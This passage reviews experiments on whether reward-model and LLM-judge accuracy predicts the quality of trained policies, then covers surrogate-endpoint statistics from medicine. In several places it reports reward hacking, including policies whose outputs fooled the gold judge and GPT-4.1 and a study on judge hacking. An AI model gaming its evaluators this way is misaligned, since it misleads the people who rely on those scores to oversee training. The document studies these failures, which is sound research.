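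The Llama-based reward models were clearly able to judge Tulu's ordinary answers, or they would have failed under best-of-16 too. The trouble presumably started when PPO moved the policy towards answers that it had rarely written before. It is unclear why a shared origin helps at that point. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, so the mismatch was not large. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, which might play a part. There were only three Llama-based reward models, so the cause may also have been something peculiar to them.

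The nine matched reward models spanned 19 points in accuracy on RewardBench 2, but the policies they trained scored within 1.2 points of each other. One reason may be that the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, across several training settings. This hides overoptimisation, because a reward model that ruins the policy late in training is still judged by an earlier, better checkpoint. A developer without a reliable way to pick the best checkpoint could see larger differences between reward models.

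Malik and colleagues recommend that developers train their own reward model instead of downloading the top one. They would use the top model's training data and method but start from a model closely related to the policy. This seems sensible, and it takes much less compute than testing every available reward model with PPO.

### A few reward models can decide the correlation

The correlation of 0.72 for PPO depends entirely on the three reward models with flipped labels. Across the other 14, it is −0.72. Those 14 have a correlation of +0.66 under best-of-16, so the sign depends on how the developer uses the reward models. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation with PPO results is about −0.25, but the PPO results are so close together that this correlation means very little.

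The positive and negative correlations are each correct for some set of reward models. The positive correlation shows that a very bad reward model trains a very bad policy, but this rarely helps a developer choose a reward model, because they are unlikely to consider one that scores 6 per cent where guessing scores 25. A developer choosing among a few respectable candidates needs the correlation among similar models, which can be much lower than the correlation across a wider range.

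The correlation in Frick and colleagues' table also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, and falls from 0.71 to 0.28 without them. These were the two best performers, and removing the top two would weaken most correlations, so the drop does not refute the finding. But several of the researchers had also worked on Athene, and the finding would be more convincing if the relationship were visible among the other seven models.

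With six reward models, a single one can matter even more. Ma and colleagues wrote pairs of generally good answers that differed in whether they covered what a particular user wanted, and had human annotators check this. They then used the reward models to improve a very small policy (half a billion parameters), and a larger language model rated the results against each user's wishes.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Policy's rating, best-of-16 | Policy's rating, PPO |
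|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model trained the best policy, but the least accurate one, InternLM2-1.8B, trained the second best. That second result accounts for most of the weakness in the correlation. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the rank correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.70 under best-of-16 and from 0.37 to 0.90 under PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, because a surrogate ought to get cases like this right, where a reward model with near-chance accuracy on personal preferences trains one of the best personalised policies.

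The PPO runs also look unstable. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society, down from 0.14 before training. So at least some of the apparent disagreement between accuracy and outcome could come from training runs that went wrong for other reasons.

Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy figure comes from about a thousand pairs in each subject area. This makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but the correlation is still imprecise because it is calculated from only six reward models.

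### Test sets that predict better

Some of these correlations may be weak because of the test set. Wen and colleagues investigated this most thoroughly by changing the prompts and answers used to measure accuracy while keeping the reward models and policies the same.

**Prompts.** Under best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policy's results in mathematics. For accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts, the correlation with those results was between 0.24 and 0.34. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with results in mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO mixes the effects of different prompts because one policy learns from all of them. Rewording the test prompts also gradually weakened the correlation under PPO.

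Malik and colleagues saw a similar pattern under best-of-16. The mathematics part of RewardBench 2 predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well, while the part on factual errors correlated most strongly with the average result. Ma and colleagues found that two older tests of personalisation had rank correlations of at most 0.14 with their outcomes. Their own test did better, although its correlations were still low.

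In experiments by Wen and colleagues, testing a reward model on answers written by the policy it would train did not reliably improve the correlation. Compared with the original RewardBench answers, the policy's own answers lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n and raised it slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, under PPO.

The quality of the answers mattered more. The most useful pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. This is plausibly because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model compares good answers for more of the run. If so, a test set full of obviously bad answers would measure an ability that matters mainly at the start of training.

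Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by only 0.02 or 0.03, and labelling more answers takes more work. With a fixed number of human comparisons, extra answers per prompt still helped somewhat under best-of-n but had no clear benefit under PPO.

A reward model can have high average accuracy and still be poor in one subject. Frick and colleagues therefore compared reward models on their weakest categories, after putting the categories on a common scale. With this measure, the correlation with human votes peaked at 0.80. They reason that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, which fits well with what we know about overoptimisation.

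The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is tiny for a sample of nine policies, though. Frick and colleagues also computed 12 measures across 12 categories, and with so many candidates, some will predict nine results well by luck. Looking at the weakest category is attractive mainly because of the reasoning behind it. Showing that it works better than the average across categories would require a new set of reward models.

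### Why the studies reach different answers

Every study that published figures for both accuracy and outcome includes reward models with nearly equal accuracy but clearly different outcomes. In the human-vote experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward were within half a point of each other in accuracy, but their policies were 28 Arena points apart, more than the margins of error can explain. Across the studies, accuracy correlates positively with best-of-n results, though the correlation ranges from 0.26 to 0.87.

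Much of that range probably comes from which reward models the researchers included. Malik and colleagues chose 113 that varied widely in quality, and they used a fairly weak model to write the answers. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 was therefore measured on a policy that still makes many mistakes. For a stronger policy, accuracy on an easy test will probably be less informative.

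The optimisation method explains another part. In experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, PPO gave lower correlations than best-of-n for the same reward models. The human-vote study by Frick and colleagues used DPO on answers that the starting policy had already written, which makes it closer to best-of-n than to PPO. Its encouraging result may not carry over to a long run of reinforcement learning, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need reward models with different qualities.

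The relationship between reward model and policy also matters, at least under PPO. In their PPO experiments, Wen and colleagues used only reward models built on the model they then trained, so they could not have seen the failure that Malik and colleagues found with Llama-based reward models. A public leaderboard mixes reward models of many origins, and its ranking does not show which one suits a particular policy. This may also be why Shang and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy and improvement.

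Developers who plan to use best-of-n can reasonably default to the reward model that is most accurate on a relevant test set. For PPO, accuracy seems more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among good ones. Malik and colleagues likewise call a good score necessary but not sufficient. Once the bad models are rejected, short training runs with two or three of the remaining ones would be more informative than measuring accuracy more precisely.

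These studies also provide limited evidence about alignment because they measured only benchmark performance, human approval, or another model's judgments. None tested whether the policies had learned to flatter users or cheat on tasks, so a reward model could be the best choice by every measure in this literature and still teach a policy to do either.

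## Experiments that swap language-model judges

A reward model always scores an answer in the same way. A language-model judge is easier to adjust, because developers can rewrite its instructions, let it reason before it decides, or give it a list of criteria to check. These choices, along with the model itself, influence both the judge's agreement with people and its effect on a policy, but the two don't always change together.

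Few researchers have compared language-model judges by training a policy with each one, mainly because of the cost. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the strongest way to validate a judge, but uses a cheaper test in which each judge runs a knockout tournament between eight answers to the same prompt. The winning answers indicate fairly well how a judge will perform under best-of-n, but less well how it will perform in reinforcement learning.

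### An early comparison of AI labellers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked whether labels from a language model could replace human labels in training. Their labeller was Google's PaLM 2. They measured "AI labeler alignment", the share of answer pairs in which the labeller and a human annotator preferred the same answer. The labeller gave a probability for each answer, but the measure only used which probability was higher, so a 51–49 preference counted as much as a 99–1 preference. For summaries, they kept only the pairs on which annotators had been confident, which probably made agreement higher than it would have been on all pairs.

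"RLAIF vs. RLHF" compares two policies, one trained with a reward model fitted to AI labels and the other with a reward model fitted to human labels. The paper defines alignment as agreement with human labels, so the human labels have perfect alignment and the AI labels don't. Yet people preferred the two policies' summaries equally often, and their answers in helpful dialogue almost equally often. In the harmlessness test, people rated 88 per cent of answers harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, against 76 per cent for the policy trained on human labels and 64 per cent for the starting policy.

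Lee and colleagues then replaced the large labeller with the smallest PaLM 2 model, the same size as the policy. They found that smaller labellers agreed less with human preferences and were more easily swayed by the order of the answers. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting policy's 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the policy trained with the large labeller. The labeller with higher agreement produced the better policy, as expected if agreement predicts policy quality, but the difference was small.

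Changing how the small model's verdicts were used to train the policy had a larger effect. When the small model scored the policy's answers directly from 1 to 10, with no reward model in between, people preferred the new policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74 per cent of the time, and to those of the policy trained through a reward model 60 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on the starting policy's answers and becomes out of date as the policy changes.

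### Equal agreement with a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much more controlled comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges learned in two stages, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then by earning rewards for scores close to the gold judge's.

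The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. They then used the judges to train three small language models with GRPO. A full run of 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 processors.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 89.72 | Fell late in training |
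| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, second stage only | 85.99 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, second stage only | 85.10 | Fell late in training |

Two judges had almost the same agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, but opposite results. The 4B judge, which had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, trained policies that the gold judge rated increasingly highly. The 8B judge, which had been rewarded only for matching scores, led to overoptimisation. So did the judge with the highest agreement in the table, even though it used marking criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

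The decline was not visible in the training scores, because most policies eventually got close to full marks from the judge used to train them. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline with non-reasoning judges. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges also led to different results when they compared two answers instead of scoring one. Training with a non-reasoning judge that was right on 90.0 per cent of pairs led to severe overoptimisation, while the gold judge strongly favoured the policy trained with a reasoning judge that was right on 94.8 per cent.

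Liu and colleagues read the apparently successful policies' answers and found that the high scores came from outputs that deceived the gold judge. Similar outputs also deceived GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. The two judges in the matched pair had the same agreement and still trained policies that behaved very differently, but this finding means that neither had trained a good policy by the end of the run. In the rows of the table where the gold judge's scores kept rising, those scores were wrong.

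The most plausible explanation is that a judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge shares many of its weaknesses, so an answer that fools one will often fool the other. If so, imitating the gold judge's reasoning gave these judges the evaluator's weaknesses rather than making them harder to fool. Scoring policies with a different model, the usual precaution, would not have been enough, since GPT-4.1 was fooled as well.

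A person who read a few dozen answers would have noticed the problem. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, and a sudden improvement late in training is a good reason to read the policy's answers.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues found another closely matched pair of judges, and their outcome depended less on one model's opinion. The judges were Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and RRM-32B, a larger model trained specially for judging. Their accuracies were 74.1 and 74.7 per cent on HelpSteer3, 87.9 and 88.5 per cent on RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 per cent on PPE. They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer from another model, and −1 otherwise.

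Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks that included mathematics, programming and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The researchers then looked at the judges' reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and gives its advice as a list, and the other is clinical. A judge correctly prefers the kind answer, but explains that the list makes it easier to read. An accuracy test still counts this judgment as correct because it scores only the choice, not the reason.

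In a fixed test set, good answers and superficial features often occur together, so a judge can reach the right verdict from either. Training can separate the two, because the policy writes new answers in which they need not occur together. A policy rewarded by a judge that favors lists can learn to write cold answers in list form, and the judge will still approve them.

Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as faithful only if it was correct and the judge's reason matched a reference reason. On HelpSteer3, 74.7 per cent of RRM-32B's verdicts were correct, but 59 per cent of those had the wrong reason, so 30.6 per cent of all its verdicts were faithful. For Qwen3-14B, 40 per cent of correct verdicts had the wrong reason, and 44.5 per cent of all verdicts were faithful.

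They also trained new judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Some were rewarded for every correct verdict, while others, trained with a method called R-Align, were rewarded only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. The policy in the table started with an average benchmark score of 53.9.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Faithful verdicts on HelpSteer3 (%) | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
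| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | Collapsed during training |

Across these judges, accuracy correlated with the policy's average score at 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE. The share of faithful verdicts correlated with that score at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96, respectively.

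The contrast is impressive, but it rests on only seven judges, so the margins of error are wide, and one judge, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the difference. Across the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy, against 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for faithful verdicts. Accuracy therefore predicted reasonably well, except that it missed the disaster with RRM-32B. That is a serious failing in a screening test, whose main purpose is to catch such cases, but it doesn't mean that accuracy has almost no predictive value.

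The results also call for caution because the team trained four of the seven judges, two of them with the method it proposed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reason matched them. People checked its decisions on only 53 examples, where it did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. But an answer can be better for several reasons, and a judge may lose credit for giving a valid one that Gemini 3 Pro did not choose. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any judge tested, perhaps partly because it was compared with its own explanations. A judge's written reason may also not be what produced its verdict.

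Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of its correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40 to 47 per cent. Agreement with people may therefore be least informative for judges that developers have optimised for it.

### Tied scores and finer scales

The experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* kept the same judge model and changed only how it gave verdicts. The tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own list of criteria, such as whether an answer about iron supplements mentions their side effects. The judge checked an answer against each criterion, and the weighted results made up the reward.

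The researchers trained two small policies, each with one to two billion parameters, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They tested each policy on two sets of questions in its subject, which gave 16 comparisons for each change to the judge. They measured the judge's accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

| Change to the judge | Effect on policies | Effect on accuracy |
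|---|---|---|
| Rates each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Higher in most settings with Qwen, lower in all with GPT-OSS |
| Gives its verdict before its explanation | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings |
| Checks all criteria at once instead of one at a time | Better in only 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

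Changing the order of verdict and explanation, or having the judge check all criteria at once, moved its accuracy and usefulness in the same direction. Giving the verdict first helped the smaller judge most, possibly because a mistaken explanation otherwise led it to a wrong verdict. This judge also approved more criteria when it checked the whole list at once, especially those near the start and middle.

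When 0–10 ratings were compared with true-or-false verdicts, the more accurate format tended to train the worse policy. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings were usually more accurate but trained the better policy in only three of eight. The way accuracy was measured may partly explain this. A rating that is one point off gets 90 per cent credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict gets none, so the two formats' accuracy figures are not quite comparable.

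The researchers attribute the success of ratings to fewer tied rewards. If a question has seven equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only eight different rewards, while ratings allow 71. Suppose six of a policy's eight answers to a question receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. Then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and GRPO favours neither answer in those pairs. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

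Ties cannot fully explain the result, because they became less common with both judges, whereas ratings helped mainly with one. In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B judged one policy's medical answers without writing explanations. During the first 80 training steps, 69 per cent of pairs were tied, and in 39 per cent of groups all eight answers had the same reward. For a second policy, the judge wrote an explanation before each verdict, and these figures were 35 and 6 per cent. Yet the two policies finished with almost identical scores, 0.262 and 0.261 on one test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. The tie rates come from a single run and may be unusual, but many ties evidently need not lower a policy's final scores.

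Most of the differences between policies in this study are small. If ratings made no difference, they would still do better in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for giving the verdict before the explanation. However, the comparisons are not really independent, because each policy was evaluated on two tests. In a follow-up with a seven-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better in three of four comparisons, as did giving the verdict first.

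In this study, GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies and was also one of the three models that supplied the labels for measuring judges' accuracy. A judge that shared its errors would score higher on accuracy, and the policy trained with that judge would receive higher grades. This overlap should have made accuracy look more predictive, which strengthens the finding that accuracy did not predict the effect of ratings.

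### An accurate judge with saturated scores

Ties are an extreme case of a judge failing to separate a policy's answers. Han and colleagues study rewards that combine a judge's score with a plan's chance of success, and prove that the judge does not affect the ranking of plans in a GRPO group if it gives them all the same score.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, may have seen this problem in practice. To get a cheap judge for science questions with marking criteria, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from a model's internal state instead of asking the model to write one. GPT-4o supplied the labels. They measured agreement with GPT-4o as macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and those it fails.

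The same four-billion-parameter policy was then trained with each judge using GRPO, and GPT-4o graded the policies on 100 new questions. The starting policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

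The probe with the highest agreement trained the worst policy. The judge that gave written verdicts had by far the lowest agreement but trained the second-best policy. To look for an explanation, Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from the end of each run. The 8B probe scored all 32 of its answers above 0.95 out of 1, and the standard deviation of scores within a group averaged only 0.0005. The 1.7B probe scored all four answers above 0.95 in only one of the eight groups, and its standard deviation within a group averaged 0.032.

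The 8B probe may have given the policy too little to learn from, which would fit the theory that low reward variance slows training. But GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so it treats scores of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 the same as 0, 5, 5 and 10. Near-ties may therefore be worse than exact ties, because the algorithm amplifies differences that are probably noise.

Saturation could be a result of overoptimisation as well as a cause of poor training. The researchers measured the scores after 800 steps, when each policy had had plenty of time to learn what its judge scored highly. The 8B probe gave its policy's answers an average score of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.506 on the test questions. One answer that GPT-4o gave no credit was full of repeated stray formatting. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the spread of scores from the first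 steps onwards.

The gap between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is probably too large to come from the choice of test questions, because their 95 per cent confidence intervals barely overlap (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575). However, each judge was used in only one training run, and a second run might have changed the order. The agreement figures also come from probes fitted on a larger set of answers than the ones used in training. GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final grades. People preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the starting policy in 72 of 100 blind comparisons, but they did not compare it with the policy trained with the 8B probe.

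A developer can check for ties and saturation without human labels by having the judge score several of the policy's answers to each prompt and looking at the spread of the scores. This check is worth repeating during training, because a judge that separates the starting policy's answers well may stop doing so as the policy improves.

### The case for agreement

The experiments by Liu and colleagues give some support to the view that a better judge usually helps, despite these examples. Every judge without reasoning eventually led to overoptimisation, but larger ones generally delayed it and raised the peak quality that the policy reached beforehand. Longer reasoning also helped. Three 8B judges that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and the gold judge's ratings of their policies improved in the same order. The rating for the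 982-token judge is suspect because its policies fooled the gold judge, but the results on delay and peak quality don't depend on it.

A developer who stops training near the peak would therefore benefit from a judge that agrees more with humans, but needs something other than the judge's score to find the peak.

The table from Lai and colleagues also seems to support agreement as a surrogate more than its correlations suggest. Of the seven judges, the one with the highest accuracy on both HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 trained the best policy. That judge had also learned to give the right reasons, so accuracy and good reasoning are hard to separate here, but choosing the most accurate judge on either test set would still have led a developer to the best policy.

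*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides a clearer success, on phone-app tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. The researchers used GRPO to train the same seven-billion-parameter agent on easy tasks with each of four reward sources.

| Source of reward | Accuracy (%) | Success on easy tasks (%) | Success on all 116 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
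| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 |

Agents trained with more accurate judges succeeded more often on both sets of tasks. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges but made different kinds of error. When GPT-5.2 judged an attempt successful, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent for Qwen, so Qwen more often rewarded failed attempts. This would explain why GPT-5.2 trained a slightly better agent, but the researchers call the comparison only suggestive. The agents' success rates come from each run's best checkpoint, and at the final checkpoint these two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks.

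Four sources of reward is a very small sample. If the checker that scored the finished agents had also trained the best one, that agent had an unfair advantage. But we should expect agreement to work relatively well as a surrogate on tasks with a clear outcome, because a judge that only has to decide whether an alarm was set for seven o'clock has less room to reward attractive style.

The broadest support comes from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which covers 12 combinations of judge and policy. It measures a judge's quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The correct answers were known, so the outcome did not depend on a gold judge's ratings. Judges with a higher AUC were hacked less severely, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within a family of models, the larger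 judge was also hacked less.

The interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation treats the 12 combinations as independent even though they share judges and policies. The models were also small, with policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters and judges of at most 8 billion, and the experiment covered one task without a KL penalty. More importantly, although the policies fooled better judges less, training with these judges did not detectably improve the policies' accuracy on new questions. Rewards based on the known answers did improve the larger policy under the same training recipe, so the judges were the reason that policy didn't improve.

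## Estimating how well agreement predicts outcomes across experiments

Judge-swap experiments have produced correlations between judge accuracy and policy quality ranging from −0.72 to 0.87, many of them from fewer than ten judges. A correlation from so few judges can be far from the true value by chance. Even if the correlation is correct, a developer can't use it alone to determine how much more accurate a new judge must be before it is worth adopting. Medical statisticians worked on both problems when they began pooling trials to validate surrogates, and most of their methods also apply to judges.

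### Treating each trial as a data point

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed the standard approach. An analyst gathers randomised trials that recorded both the surrogate and the true endpoint, then works in two stages:

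1. For each trial i, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true endpoint, βᵢ.
2. Across trials, model the pairs (αᵢ, βᵢ) as draws from one joint distribution, usually a bivariate normal.

The main result is the *trial-level R²*:

R² = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β)).

R² is the share of the variation in β that α explains. On a plot with one point per trial, an R² of 1 means the points lie on a straight line, and an R² of 0 means a straight line through them does not help predict β.

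Buyse and colleagues also calculate an individual-level R², which measures how closely the two endpoints are associated among patients within a trial. They first proposed fitting a single model to all patients in all trials. According to *Informed decision‐making*, this took so much computation that their simpler two-stage version was preferable.

Each judge and the policy trained on it provide one data point, and the team fits a line across these points. Agreement has only one value per judge, so the team can't calculate an individual-level R².

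R² leaves out some things that a developer needs to know. Daniels and Hughes write the relationship as

β = a + b × α + scatter.

A good surrogate has a slope b clearly different from zero and little scatter. The intercept a should be close to zero, because a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate should not change the outcome. If a is well below zero, a small gain on the surrogate predicts harm, even if R² is high.

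The method works only if the effects differ between trials. All its information about how well agreement predicts outcomes comes from these differences, which are a nuisance in an ordinary meta-analysis. Burzykowski, a statistician who worked on the method with Buyse, warns that the fit may fail to converge when the estimation error within trials is larger than the real differences between them. This could easily happen when comparing strong judges, whose accuracies are often within a few points of each other.

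### IQWiG's cut-offs and the surrogate threshold effect

Someone still has to decide what correlation is high enough. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments, proposed cut-offs in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). A later German version, *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011), states explicitly that the cut-offs apply to the limits of the 95 per cent confidence interval, not to the estimate.

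| Confidence interval for the correlation | Verdict on the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Lower limit at least 0.85 | Valid |
| Upper limit at most 0.7 | Not valid |
| Anything else | Unclear |

These verdicts also require a highly reliable validation study that collects data systematically and covers a sufficiently narrow range of diseases and treatments. IQWiG examined 21 publications on colon and breast cancer, and none consistently met the recognised quality criteria.

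*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls IQWiG's cut-offs arbitrary, and IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review of validation studies, notes that IQWiG does not specify whether the cut-offs apply to the correlation r or its square. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to an r of 0.92, so applying them to R² is stricter. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, a breast cancer study, applies them to Pearson's r, as do the calculations below.

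When the verdict is unclear, IQWiG turns to the *surrogate threshold effect*, which Burzykowski and Buyse introduced in 2006. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint with stated confidence, usually 95 per cent. To find it, the analyst fits a line through n past trials and calculates a prediction interval for a new trial with surrogate effect x:

predicted effect ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx).

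Here s is the scatter around the line, x̄ is the average surrogate effect in the past trials, Sxx is the sum of squared distances from that average, and t comes from Student's t distribution. The threshold is the value of x at which the lower end of the interval reaches zero. More trials shrink the last two terms under the root, which represent uncertainty about the line, but not the 1, which represents the new trial's own scatter.

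A new treatment's estimated effect on the surrogate must exceed the threshold by more than the estimate's margin of error. If the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is above the threshold, IQWiG accepts this as proof of a benefit, provided the underlying studies are reliable enough. If only the 80 per cent interval is entirely above it, IQWiG calls this an indication of a benefit.

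The threshold makes a moderately correlated surrogate usable when the effect on the surrogate is large. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) simulated both routes for cancer drugs and found that the threshold route always had the better chance of validating the surrogate. That chance was still low with few trials, at about 40 per cent for five trials of 1,000 patients each with treatments that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30 per cent. Buch and Schönstein suggest that less conservative rules might help, though they work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from such rules.

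### How noise hides a relationship

Every trial measures its effects with some error, which makes the surrogate look worse than it is. Schultzberg illustrates this with a company that has a log of 200 past changes to its AI support agent. For each change, the company estimated the effect on an automatic evaluation and, in an A/B test, its effect on how often customers' problems were solved.

The true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4 across changes, and measurement error adds 1. The *reliability* of these estimates, meaning the share of their variance that is real, is 4/5 = 0.8. For the A/B tests, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the log will show only about

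0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that stopped there would conclude that the evaluation is a poor predictor. The remedy is to subtract the error variances, which the team knows from its sample sizes. Errors in the two measurements are unrelated, so they don't affect the covariance, which is about 0.465 here. The observed variances are 5 and 0.18, and the calculation is

before correction: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

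after correction: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

Schultzberg tested the correction on simulated logs of 200 changes. With a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. But a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. With a true R² of 0.2 and twice as much noise as signal, the corrected estimates averaged 0.28, which is too high.

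The correction assumes the two errors are unrelated. In a judge-swap experiment where the same gold judge supplies the labels and scores the policies, the errors are probably related, which would make the corrected figure too high. The correction also gives a wrong figure if the log includes only changes that passed an earlier screen, as many collections of popular judges do.

### A rule for releasing, testing or rejecting

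Once the company knows the relationship, it can decide which changes need an A/B test. Schultzberg's rule uses the observed gain on the evaluation, x, and a tolerated risk, here 10 per cent:

- Release the change if the probability that it fails to help customers is at most 10 per cent.
- Reject it if the probability that it helps is at most 10 per cent.
- Run an A/B test in all other cases.

If the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, these probabilities are easy to calculate. In the example, the average change gains 0.5 points on the evaluation and 0.05 points in solved problems. The evaluation's standard error is 1 point. The predicted effect on solved problems is then

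0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.216. The slope is the covariance divided by the *noisy* variance, 0.465/5, so an imprecise evaluation pulls every prediction towards the average. To keep the risk at 10 per cent, the prediction must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Solving for x gives

x = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 2.94 points.

The company can therefore release changes that gain at least 2.94 points and reject those that lose at least 3.02. It would release 14 per cent of changes and reject 6 per cent this way, but the other 80 per cent would still need an A/B test, even with a true R² of 0.6. The release threshold rises to 5.18 points if the evaluation's standard error doubles, and to 6.28 if R² is only 0.3.

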